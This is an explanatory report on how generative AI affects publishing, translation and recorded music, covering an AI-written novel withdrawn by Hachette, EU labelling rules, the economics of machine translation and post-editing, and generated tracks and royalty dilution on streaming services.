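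Ballard self-published the book in February 2025, and Hachette's British arm released it that autumn. Readers had complained for months that the prose seemed AI-generated. The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy then gathered evidence that the New York Times used in its own investigation, according to Jane Friedman, who writes about the book trade. Pangram estimated that AI had generated about 78% of the text. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one a day after the New York Times presented its evidence, according to The Washington Times (2026).

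Ballard denies writing the book with AI and told the New York Times that a friend who edited it had used AI without her knowledge. If so, even an honest author could have given Hachette a false assurance.

Hachette requires submissions to be original and asks authors to disclose whether they use AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group shelves “Shy Girl” horror novel* (2026). Like the Authors Guild's system, this depends on the author's word. O'Keefe's agency also had a contract clause prohibiting AI, and she had asked O'Connor Mertens about it before taking her on. If an agent and a publisher both rely on the same assurance, they provide only one check between them.

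A publisher can still be a better guarantor than an unknown seller because it loses money and reputation when readers feel cheated. But withdrawing a book also costs money, which gives the publisher a reason to wait. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reported that McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the online complaints. In the same article, the publishing researcher Rachel Noorda saw Hachette's decision more as a response to readers' objections than as a matter of principle. If she is right, the publisher's guarantee depends on readers noticing a problem and making it public.

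Other publishers have since acted on incomplete evidence. The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal could not establish how Orélien had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition of Orélien's novel, citing undisclosed use of AI.

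Such decisions may make a publisher's list more trustworthy but can also make publishers less willing to take a chance on new writers. Picture agencies face less pressure to establish who made a work, since a legal guarantee like Getty's can cover generated images too.

### What European law requires

Governments can also require sellers to label generated work. The labelling duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). They apply even though the EU has put penalties for high-risk AI systems on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December as the starting date, but that is probably when a grace period ends for generators that were already on the market in August.

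Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. Organisations and professionals who use the generators have a narrower duty to tell the public, which covers deepfakes (pictures, sound or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events) and generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers may avoid having to label their content.

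A publisher can therefore sell a generated romance in the EU without telling readers, and a generated drawing of a dragon needs no visible label either. Both should carry the machine-readable mark, and a bookshop or picture library could use it to show buyers a label if it is still there. But a seller can remove a mark stored in a picture's metadata by taking a screenshot, and can weaken or destroy a mark hidden in a text's wording by rewriting the text.

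## Translation: cheap drafts, human checking and responsibility for errors

People who buy a translated contract or user manual want it to be accurate and rarely care whether a person wrote it. Many can't judge the accuracy themselves because they read only one of the two languages. Translators faced competition from machines long before illustrators did, so there are seventy years of predictions to compare with what happened.

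### Predictions from 1954 to 2024

In January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machine translation might well be a reality in important areas of several languages (*Electronic Translation*, Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954). He added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one.

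The computer had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words. One rule governed word order. The dictionary attached the number 21 to the Russian word for "general" and 110 to the word for "major". When the computer found a 110 after a 21, it printed the two words in reverse, giving "major general". Dostert thought translating scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules.

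His forecast was wrong. Georgetown's own project still needed people to correct its output in 1962, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). ALPAC, a committee that advised the US agencies funding the research, called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". The sentences from 1954 were easier to read than four newer systems' translations of an ordinary article on space biology ten years later.

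ALPAC's own forecast, that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, held up much better. Babel Fish, one of the first widely available online services, appeared only in 1997, according to the Oxford professor Carl Benedikt Frey. But ALPAC gave no date, and its report may have helped the forecast come true. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, credits the report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years.

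Official forecasters later overestimated how many translators employers would need. An early edition of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* forecast growth from 58,400 jobs in 2010 to 83,000 in 2020. Montclair State University's *Translation and Interpreting* repeats a later forecast of 92,900 jobs by 2022. In 2016, Google switched to neural translation, which uses neural networks trained on existing translations. The Bureau then predicted 80,300 jobs by 2026, according to the trade publication Slator.

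The Bureau counted about 78,300 jobs in 2023, as Slator reported, and 73,900 in 2025. If the 2023 count is a fair guide, the forecast for 2022 was roughly 15,000 too high. The 2026 forecast would require employers to add 6,400 jobs in a single year, after two years of decline.

Sceptics of automation were also less accurate than they seem, because some translators lost work to software that was still worse than a person. The World Economic Forum's *AI won't replace human translators yet. Here are 3 reasons why* (2018) argued that the human brain was still by far the best translation technology. Its headline was correct, since people still translate for a living, though it gave no time frame. But the review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of a freelance platform where upgrades to Google Translate reduced the number of routine translation jobs by 13–20%. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*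 found that creative translation suffered less from the neural upgrade.

In November 2024 Vasco Pedro, chief executive of the translation company Unbabel, said it was hard to see how in three years "you will need humans to be translating anything", according to Tech.co's *AI Will Replace Humans in This Industry ‘in Three Years’ Claims CEO*. He was launching an AI translation service at the time. The Standard's *AI to surpass humans in translation* reported that he also conceded that legal translators still handled contracts better than machines. Taken literally, his forecast for November 2027 will almost certainly fail, because one court that insists on a human translator would refute it. A forecast that machines would take half of paid translation would be much harder to dismiss.

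### When a human check pays

ALPAC argued against machine translation partly because of its cost. The US Air Force had a unit that translated Russian by computer and then paid people to correct the result, which cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words in total. Outside translators charged $33. A government service that used 4,000 freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and ALPAC's experts judged its work better. Most of the Air Force's money went to correcting the text and putting the pages together, so a faster computer would have saved little.

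A machine draft now costs almost nothing, so machine translation expands the market as well as competing with human translators. ALPAC had dismissed claims of a translation shortage, arguing that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable." Free machine translation later met some of that demand. After eBay introduced limited machine translation in 2014, American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17–21%, according to a study in *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020). Few people selling a used camera lens would have paid a translator to describe it in Spanish, so most of those translations probably didn't replace human work.

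Whether a person should check the draft depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a machine translates a document for $5 and a human check costs $100. One translation in a hundred contains a serious error, and the check always removes it. Without a check, the expected loss is 1% of the cost of an error. The check therefore pays when

0.01 × (cost of an error) > $100

which means when an error would cost more than $10,000. A mistake on a hotel's breakfast menu costs far less than that. A wrong dose on a drug label or a wrong penalty clause in a contract can easily cost more.

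The $10,000 limit rises as machine translation improves. If only one translation in a thousand contained a serious error, the human check would be worth paying for only above $100,000. An automatic check would also raise the limit. The last column of the table assumes one that costs $5 and catches nine errors in ten. Each figure is the price of the translation and any check plus the expected loss from errors.

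| Cost of a serious error | Machine only | With a human check | With an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $15 | $105 | $11 |
| $10,000 | $105 | $105 | $20 |
| $100,000 | $1,005 | $105 | $110 |
| $1 million | $10,005 | $105 | $1,010 |

With the automatic check available, human checking is the cheapest choice only when an error would cost more than $95,000. Human checkers also miss errors, and if a tired one overlooked a fifth of the serious ones, the original limit would rise from $10,000 to $12,500.

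These sums apply only if whoever pays for the check also bears the loss. A company that skips the check on a patient leaflet saves $100, but a patient who takes the wrong dose because of a translation error suffers the harm. Unless the law or the contract makes the company pay for that harm, it will check less than it should.

### What a certified translator sells

Clients pay a translator or an agency partly to have somebody to hold responsible. A certified translation comes with a signed statement that it is complete and accurate. American immigration authorities require one with every foreign-language document, and the translator must also declare that they are competent. In Germany and Spain, public authorities or courts authorise sworn translators, whose stamp makes a translation acceptable for official use.

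Interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, often need their own credentials. Most American states require certification for court interpreters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current *Interpreters and Translators*, and medical interpreters have to keep what they hear confidential. In Quebec, anyone may translate, but only people who qualify through the professional association may legally call themselves certified translators.

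A legal requirement for a certified translator's signature keeps a person in the process but doesn't preserve all the hours of work, because the translator can correct a machine's draft and sign the result. If translating a birth certificate took an hour and checking a draft takes fifteen minutes, one translator can certify four times as many, and the same volume of work may need only a quarter of the people.

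Liability alone protects human work even less. An agency could promise to cover its clients' losses and then send them unchecked machine output. If a serious error would cost a client $2,000 and occurs once in a hundred documents, the promise costs the agency an average of $20 per document, much less than the $100 for a human check. Getty similarly indemnifies customers who use its generated images. Human checking is less likely to be displaced where errors are very expensive, where the law requires a person, or where money can't repair the harm, as in a criminal trial.

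Confidentiality is another reason to hire human translators. A translator commenting on a post at Understanding AI said that many jobs remain because companies don't want a machine translation provider to see their private documents. That argument was stronger when most machine translation meant pasting text into a free website. A law firm can now run a capable model on its own computers, without sending the text to a provider.

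### Post-editing

When a client wants a cheap draft and a human check, the translator's job becomes post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that this change lowered rates. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, said one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had roughly halved their rates per word.

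To earn as much per hour as before, Čermoch would have to get through more than three times as much video. Some drafts are good enough for that, but checking them carefully can be slow. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the newspaper that a post-editor has to study the source and the machine's version at the same time. He considers this two or three times harder than translating, for half the pay. Post-editors who keep to their standards lose income, and working faster to make up for it lets more errors through. A client who can't read the translation may not notice the errors for a long time.

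The pattern is older than neural translation. In an ALPAC experiment, post-editing took as long as translating, "yet people said they were willing to do it for less per word!" ALPAC didn't explain why. The work may have looked easier than it was, or translators may have had little bargaining power, since the US Employment Service had about 500 of them registered at the time and no request for a full-time one in Washington.

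Čermoch told the Financial Times that the work had lost everything he loved about it and become "boring and bland and lifeless". The newspaper contrasts translators with experienced software developers, who now leave the typing to AI and have more time for judgement and design. Translators kept the routine part of their work and lost the interesting part, which was working out how to say something in another language. Many experienced translators refuse to post-edit, and less skilled people take their place. This resembles what Autor and Thompson found among inventory clerks, whose pay fell after software took over the expert tasks and more people could do the rest.

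Translators who choose their own tools may feel differently from those who are forced to post-edit. In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed 41 translators, nearly all of them Chinese, and analysed survey answers from 268 who used generative AI. Those who relied on it heavily tended to have a weaker professional identity, especially when they used it for tasks that require expertise. The analysis left out 84 people who didn't use generative AI, so it probably misses many of those who dislike it most.

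*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes the harm more to how companies use the software than to the software itself, citing platforms that impose badly paid post-editing and automate the allocation of jobs and the evaluation of translators. In a survey of 381 members of the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026), those who had steady work from an agency and fair dealings with its project managers were more satisfied and felt more fairly paid. An agency could therefore use machine drafts without making the job as miserable as Čermoch describes, but an agency competing on price has little reason to do so.

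### Google Translate and American jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) tried to measure the effect on employment by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They used local search interest in Google Translate to estimate how much people used it. Translator employment did worse in areas where estimated use was higher.

A simple comparison of areas could hide displacement, because a city that receives many immigrants may both use Google Translate more and hire more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but affects translators' jobs in no other way. Their estimate relies only on the differences in use that this factor explains, so immigration should no longer distort it. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where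 there should be none.

Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would have been without machine translation. The Bureau's figures show that the number of jobs still rose by about 19,900 over those years, so displacement here means slower growth. By this estimate, the occupation would have grown by about 82% without machine translation, instead of 34%.

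If employment had grown by 42% per decade, as the Bureau forecast, and kept that pace until 2023, there would have been about 92,000 jobs, roughly 14,000 more than there were. By this rough check, the estimate of 28,000 jobs in lost growth looks high. However, the Bureau's forecasters may have allowed for some effect of translation software, since they mentioned that computers had made the work easier.

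People in the industry object to how the study measures use. A blog post by the translation software company Wxrks argues that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while large companies, which buy most translation, go through vendors and procurement teams. Wxrks has an interest in the debate, but searches are an indirect measure of what those clients do. Translators also work remotely. If a bank in New York stops hiring a translator in Ohio, a comparison of local areas will record the cause in New York and the lost job in Ohio, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was.

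Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that demand for language skills fell outside translation too. Where people used machine translation more, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills grew more slowly or fell. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering.

Frey also notes that the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. This is weak evidence that the industry flourished while its workers suffered. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so revenue fell after inflation. The revenue figure also comes to nearly half a million dollars per American translator and interpreter, so it must cover much more than their work.

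### Employment, pay and surveys

Most of the decline since 2023 seems to have been among freelancers. The Bureau classed 32% of translators and interpreters as self-employed in 2023 and 28% in 2025. This implies that the number of self-employed fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. Over a longer period, employed translators and interpreters have also declined as a share of all American employment, to almost 20% below the peak, according to the Financial Times.

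In May 2010, translators and interpreters with an employer earned a median of $43,300, 28% more than the median for all occupations. By May 2025 their median was $60,170, and the gap had narrowed to 18%. The Financial Times reports that typical pay for translators is now below the average for the whole economy. Both can be true if the newspaper's average is the mean, which a minority of very high earners pulls well above the median.

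The Bureau expects 75,400 jobs in 2035, a rise of 2%. One reason it gives is that computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do in most cases." Its forecast for 2020 included nearly the same sentence. Machine translation has improved enormously since then, so the sentence is weak evidence about the next ten years.

Employment can also hold steady while earnings fall. Suppose pay for 100 subtitlers falls from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, and they work twice as fast. If there is also twice as much video to subtitle, all 100 keep their jobs and hours. Each now earns $3 in the time it used to take to earn $5, a 40% fall that employment counts would not show.

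Surveys of translators give a better view of such changes. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited about 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 completed the whole questionnaire. Respondents commonly reported that they had lost work to AI, that clients insisted on its use, and that their work was shifting towards post-editing. When asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% said yes, 52.8% said no and the rest were undecided. Even so, 44% had mixed feelings about AI, the most common response, and more felt positive than negative.

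The sample is small, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But anyone who had already given up translating would probably have left the association. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

Post-editing does not yet dominate everywhere. In the British survey, it made up 23.5% of respondents' work on average, though for almost a fifth of them it was more than half. In a French survey from 2022, 57% of translators refused to do it because they found it dull or badly paid. The agency GTS Translation reports that nearly 90% of translators do some post-editing. This is compatible with the British figure because the 90% includes people who post-edit only one job a month. In the same survey, 37% said AI was significantly reducing their opportunities.

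### Contracts, subtitles, novels and interpreting

Subtitling involves a large volume of text, and errors do little harm. A clumsy line in a comedy annoys viewers but doesn't lead to lawsuits, and no law requires a certified subtitler. Unsurprisingly, the steepest cut the Financial Times reports is in subtitling. Bowker and Rodrigues mention a European survey that found growing business in entertainment, arts and culture in 2026, so the amount of work there may rise while rates fall.

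Legal translators have more protection, because a mistake in a contract can cost millions and courts may demand a certified translation. Yet the translator whose agencies halved their rates does some legal work. High stakes seem to have kept human translators involved without protecting their per-word rates.

Errors in literary translation rarely have expensive legal consequences, but a novel can fail if the prose is flat. Language Hat discusses an example from the translator Daniel Hahn, the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" ("Are you tired?"). The French shows the sex of the person addressed and, in the novel, that two characters who used to speak formally have become closer. English marks neither, so the translator has to convey both in some other way. A language model given the whole novel may also detect these details, so the example is better evidence of how hard the task is than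 of whether it needs a person.

Literary translators have less protection than court interpreters if publishers decide that readers will accept a cheaper version. In 2024, some translators in the Society of Authors, a union that represents many book translators, told it that they had lost work. In *Are Translators Necessary?*, Kronenberg (2025) uses literary translation to ask whether people want a society that pushes workers aside and de-skills them. That question would remain even if readers wouldn't pay more for a human translation.

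Interpreters work live, often in courts, hospitals and schools, where they can ask a witness or patient what they meant before a misunderstanding does harm. The Bureau also expects video calls to increase demand for sign language interpreters. Official American figures count interpreters and translators together, so growth in interpreting could hide a steeper fall in written translation. Computer translation of live speech is also improving, and certification rules will probably protect court interpreters for longer than those at business meetings.

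### Automating the check

Post-editing looks like a stable division of labour only if checking continues to need a person. Unbabel's earlier system paired AI with human editors, but the service it launched in 2024 relies on AI alone, according to *Unbabel CEO’s Shocking Prediction* (Yadav, 2024). The Financial Times was also told that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the raw output. In terms of the earlier example, these companies' errors are either rarer than one in a hundred or cost less than $10,000. Some of the companies may also be underestimating errors they cannot see.

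If expensive documents continue to need human checkers, those checkers will need training. Beginners used to practise on simple, general texts, which machines now translate. Of the 48 Quebec respondents in a position to supervise trainees, 23 said that AI had made them less willing or no longer willing to do so. Among the 186 who described their experience, 91 had worked for more than twenty years and four for two years or less.

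## Recorded music and the services that control access to listeners

A translation client can save money by choosing a machine, but a music subscriber usually saves nothing by choosing generated songs, because one monthly fee covers the whole catalogue. Cheap production can still hurt musicians, because uploaders can post enormous numbers of songs and companies that need music can stop paying people to write it.

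### How a track finds listeners and earns money

Musicians send recordings to streaming services through a record label or a distributor such as DistroKid. Listeners who already know the artist can search for the track. Other listeners will find it only if it appears in the service's automated recommendations or on a playlist. The service's staff choose the tracks for editorial playlists, so the company that sells the subscription also decides much of what its customers hear.

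Most services pay pro-rata royalties, which means each track earns a share of the royalty pool equal to its share of all streams. Suppose the pool for one month is $100,000 and people play human-made tracks 20 million times. Each stream earns half a cent, so a singer with 200,000 streams gets $1,000. If generated tracks then get a million streams, they take a share of the same pool.

- If those streams replace human-made ones, human musicians have 19 million streams out of 20 million and receive $95,000.
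- If they are extra, human musicians still have 20 million, but out of 21 million, and receive about $95,200.

In the second case the singer gets about $952, even though the singer has as many listeners as before. The greeting-card designers lost nothing when their market expanded, because the new buyers spent additional money. But music subscribers pay the same fee however much they play, so extra streams of generated music reduce musicians' income nearly as much as streams lost to it.

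Fake plays also divert money from the pool, as the law firm Venable (2026) points out. Suppose the average subscriber adds $7 to the pool and plays 700 tracks a month, so each stream earns 1 cent. If the service counts a play after 30 seconds, a bot that then skips to the next track gets 86,400 plays in a 30-day month and earns $864 from a $10 subscription. That many plays of one song would look suspicious, so a cheat spreads them over thousands of songs, which a generator can supply for almost nothing. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using hundreds of thousands of generated songs to collect more than $10 million this way.

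A service could remove most of this profit by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the tracks they play. The bot could then earn back no more than its own $7. SoundCloud pays some independent artists this way, but pro-rata payment remains the norm.

### Deezer's count of generated tracks

In January 2025 the French streaming service Deezer announced software that detects generated music. It was finding about 10,000 fully generated tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*. Deezer (2025) reported that the number had tripled by September, and Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) put it at 60,000 in January 2026. The last column of the table shows the number of other tracks that Deezer's figures imply.

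| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | Up to 90,000 |

In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still reported nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day. By then the company had found 42 million in total, about 10 million more than the daily figures add up to. It may have found the extra tracks among older uploads.

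The number of generated tracks increased ninefold, but the number of other tracks shows no clear trend. The column is a rough guide, since Deezer rounds its figures and the "other" tracks include songs made partly with AI. On the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, by contrast, people uploaded fewer human-made pictures once generated ones arrived. Musicians may keep releasing songs because they earn money from concerts or enjoy making music, regardless of what streaming pays.

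Generated tracks make up a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer put their share of all streams at about 0.5% in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025) and between 1% and 3% in April 2026 (Deezer, 2026). Most are never streamed. Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that rate still held in April 2026 and the other 15% were real people listening, genuine listening to generated music was between 0.15% (1% × 0.15) and 0.45% (3% × 0.15) of all streams.

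This range is approximate because it combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a share of streams reported in 2026. "Up to 85%" could also mean the rate was lower for part of the year. With the 70% rate Deezer reported in November, the range would be 0.3% to 0.9%.

Most fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 were of tracks that its software had not identified as generated. Across the catalogue, 8% of streams that year were fraudulent, according to Deezer (2026). Even if generated tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of all fraud.

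### Reasons for the low listening figure

Deezer removes generated tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why people listen to those tracks so little. Deezer's listeners find generated songs mostly by searching for them or following links. The company also sells its detection software, so it benefits if people believe that generated music is arriving in large volumes and that detection keeps it under control.

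It is hard to estimate how much listening the exclusion prevents. If two thirds of ordinary streams begin with a recommendation or an editorial playlist, giving generated tracks the same help might triple genuine listening to them, to between 0.45% and 1.35% of all streams. The share could rise further, because people save songs they discover this way and play them again.

Comparing generated music's half of uploads with its 1–3% of streams also makes it look less popular than it is, because new tracks compete with decades of old favourites. Suppose everything uploaded since the start of 2025 gets a fifth of all streams, and a third of those uploads are generated. If generated tracks did as well as other new ones, they would get about 7% of streams rather than half. That is still at least 15 times their estimated share from genuine listening.

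Most human-made tracks get few listeners too. The data company Luminate counted 184 million tracks on streaming services in 2023, before the large increase in generated uploads, and 86% had 1,000 plays or fewer that year. A fair comparison, which Deezer has not published, would follow generated and human-made tracks by unknown artists from the day of upload, on a service that recommends both.

Deezer estimates that its detection software misses about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks, which would be 180 a day, and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks. The software may miss a larger share of songs from generators that are new to it. Missed tracks stay in the recommendations and can attract listeners, so even a few could noticeably increase listening to generated music.

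Deezer's count also leaves out songs made partly with AI. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports a figure from outside the company, that almost 40 per cent of music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. This isn't directly comparable with Deezer's figure, since a song can use AI without being entirely AI-generated.

People can also listen to generated songs without a streaming service. Users of the song generator Suno were making about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). Six months later, Deezer was receiving only about 10,000 a day from all generators, so most generated songs are probably heard only by the people who made them and their friends. Someone who spends an evening playing their own songs in Suno's app may spend less time listening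 to human musicians, and no streaming service would record that the generated songs had replaced them.

### What the services allow

Streaming services have chosen different rules for generated music. The table lists the main ones each has announced.

| Service | Rule | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels generated tracks and keeps them out of recommendations; removes those used for fraud or unplayed for six months | 2025 and 2026 |
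| Spotify | Allows generated music, but removes spam and unauthorised imitations of artists' voices; artists can disclose AI use | September 2025 |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially with AI | January 2026 |
| Apple Music | Asks labels and distributors to declare AI use | March 2026 |
| YouTube | Stops paying subscription royalties on wholly generated songs | December 2026 |

YouTube's rule, reported on 4 December in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), directly addresses dilution. In the earlier example, generated tracks would lose their claim on the $100,000 pool, and human musicians would receive all of it if YouTube kept the pool the same size. YouTube said it introduced the rule because AI music was taking money from human artists (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Wholly generated songs can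 still earn money from advertising.

The exclusion covers only songs that AI generated in full, so songs that use AI as a production aid stay in the pool (Boles, 2026, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*). An uploader might therefore add a few seconds of singing or guitar to a generated track and argue that it qualifies. YouTube will have to decide how much human work is enough, a problem the Authors Guild also faces with its certificates for books. *YouTube AI Music Policy Bars Full AI Track Payouts* (Mills, 2026) reports that YouTube will also change its algorithm to favour human-made music. If it does, the change could matter more than the payment rule to a new band that nobody is searching for yet.

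Spotify's approach protects established artists better than unknown ones. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, and since 2024 a track has needed 1,000 streams in twelve months to earn recording royalties. The threshold makes it harder to profit from thousands of songs with a handful of plays each, but it also denies payment to human beginners with small audiences. A generated song that people like can reach the threshold as easily as any other.

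Apple's system relies on honest declarations, so it has the same weakness as Amazon's disclosure rule for self-published novels.

Dilution is less of a threat to Bandcamp, because fans there buy music from particular artists, who receive most of the money. Bandcamp's ban makes more sense as a way to protect its reputation. Many customers use the site to support musicians, and would have less reason to do so if they suspected that some of the music was generated by software.

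The large record companies have tried to control generated music through the services that generate it. In 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and another generator, Udio, for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies a month later. Under Universal's deal, songs that people make on Udio's licensed service have to stay there, so they can't earn a share of Spotify's or Deezer's royalty pool. Warner's deal with Suno still lets paying users download songs, within limits.

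The record companies earn licence fees from generated music even if it takes listeners from their artists. How musicians fare depends on their share of the fees. A session guitarist whose contract provides no share would lose work and receive nothing from the fees.

### Generated acts with real audiences

Some generated songs have reached large audiences. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band whose members don't exist, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. In November a song credited to Breaking Rust topped Billboard's American chart of country downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart.

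A song credited to Jacub is better evidence, since people streamed it millions of times. It reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart in January 2026, but the organisers of Sweden's official chart excluded it because it was mainly generated. Xania Monet, a generated singer, got onto a Billboard radio chart in November 2025. A person, Telisha Jones, writes her lyrics, so the software alone doesn't explain her success.

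These hits show that listeners don't always reject generated music. They are weak evidence of how much listening it has displaced, because a handful of successes can't show how the average of tens of millions of tracks performs. But human musicians' income also depends on a small number of hits. If generated songs took one in ten places at the top of the charts, they could take a lot of money from human musicians even if almost nobody played the other generated songs.

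Evidence from people who move to Deezer from other services covers more ordinary listening. Nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Their previous services may have recommended generated tracks, so Deezer's exclusion can't have kept these playlists free of them. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully generated tracks in their playlists.

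But "at least one" can be a tiny share of a large collection. Suppose everyone has saved 500 tracks, each with the same 0.17% chance of being generated. Then 57% of people would have at least one generated track. That 0.17% is close to the bottom of the range for genuine listening on Deezer. Generated songs must be a larger share of recent additions, though, because people saved many of their tracks before song generators existed. If only the newest 50 tracks could be generated, the chance for each would have to be about 1.7%.

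Many listeners don't realise when a song is generated. In 2025 Deezer had 9,000 people judge whether each of three songs was fully generated. Only 3% got all three right, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Two of the songs were generated, so many people probably took generated songs for human ones.

Listeners' stated objections are therefore hard to test. In the 2026 survey, 60% said that wholly generated tracks should not appear in the main charts beside human-made ones, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter them out. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a setting that removes generated music from search results. The share of subscribers who use it will be better evidence than the survey, although even people with strong preferences may not change the setting.

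### Background and library music

Listeners who want music to study or fall asleep to may not care who performs it. PMP Strategy expected generated music to do particularly well on "mood" playlists for this reason. A streaming service could also profit from replacing human recordings with its own generated tracks. If it pays out $70 of every $100 it earns and its generated tracks get a fifth of streams, it can keep $14 that would otherwise go to musicians and labels, unless its contracts with the labels prevent this.

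Streaming services had a reason to use inexpensive music even before song generators became good. In 2024 the journalist Liz Pelly reported in Harper's that Spotify had filled many mood playlists with inexpensive tracks that production companies commissioned from little-known musicians. Those musicians could now lose this work, because a generator can make such tracks for less.

Library music, also called production music, is for people who need a soundtrack but not a famous song. A production company making a cookery programme, for example, can license two minutes of cheerful guitar from a library. The customer wants the right mood and length, a low price and no copyright dispute. As with stock images, viewers rarely know who made the piece, so the composer gets little protection from people's willingness to pay more for human-made work.

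PMP Strategy forecast that generated music would make up 57% of the market for business uses by 2028, a market that includes music for social media, shops, advertisements and television. In 2024 the firm described use as still limited. Nobody seems to have measured what has happened to library composers yet, which is one of the most important gaps in the evidence on music.

American record companies earned $232 million from "sync" licences in the first half of 2026, up 18.2%, according to RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026). These licences let film, television and advertising producers use a recording. The increase is weak evidence about library music, because an advertiser that pays for a well-known song wants viewers to recognise it, and they can't recognise a newly generated one. Sync income could rise even if the same advertiser generated all its background music.

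### The forecast of songwriters' losses

PMP Strategy made its forecast for CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. It predicted that generated music would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, a loss of €4 billion in that year and €10 billion over five years. As Complete Music Update notes, "music creators" here means songwriters. Performers' losses would be additional.

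The forecast measures losses against an imagined 2028 without generative AI. Songwriters' collections were about €10 billion in 2023, and PMP Strategy expected them to reach €16 billion in that scenario. Subtracting the forecast loss of €4 billion leaves €12 billion, so songwriters would earn more than in 2023 even if the forecast is exactly right.

Growth in collections alone therefore does not refute it. A rise from €10 billion to €16 billion over five years needs growth of almost 10% a year, while a rise to €12 billion needs about 4%. Collections for all kinds of creative work rose 11.3% in 2025 to €15.5 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*). But about 52% of the increase came from a new American member, The MLC, whose collections CISAC had not counted before. Without The MLC, growth was about 5.4%.

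That is closer to the path with AI, but generated music may not be the cause. Collections grew by only about 7% in 2023, when there was much less generated music, so the 10% growth that PMP Strategy assumed may have been too optimistic. The breakdown by source also doesn't fit PMP Strategy's forecast well. The firm expected digital royalties to lose the most, up to 30% by 2028. In 2025 they rose 27.9%, or about 12% if all of The MLC's contribution was digital. Television and radio royalties fell about 3%, which could reflect a decline in broadcasting.

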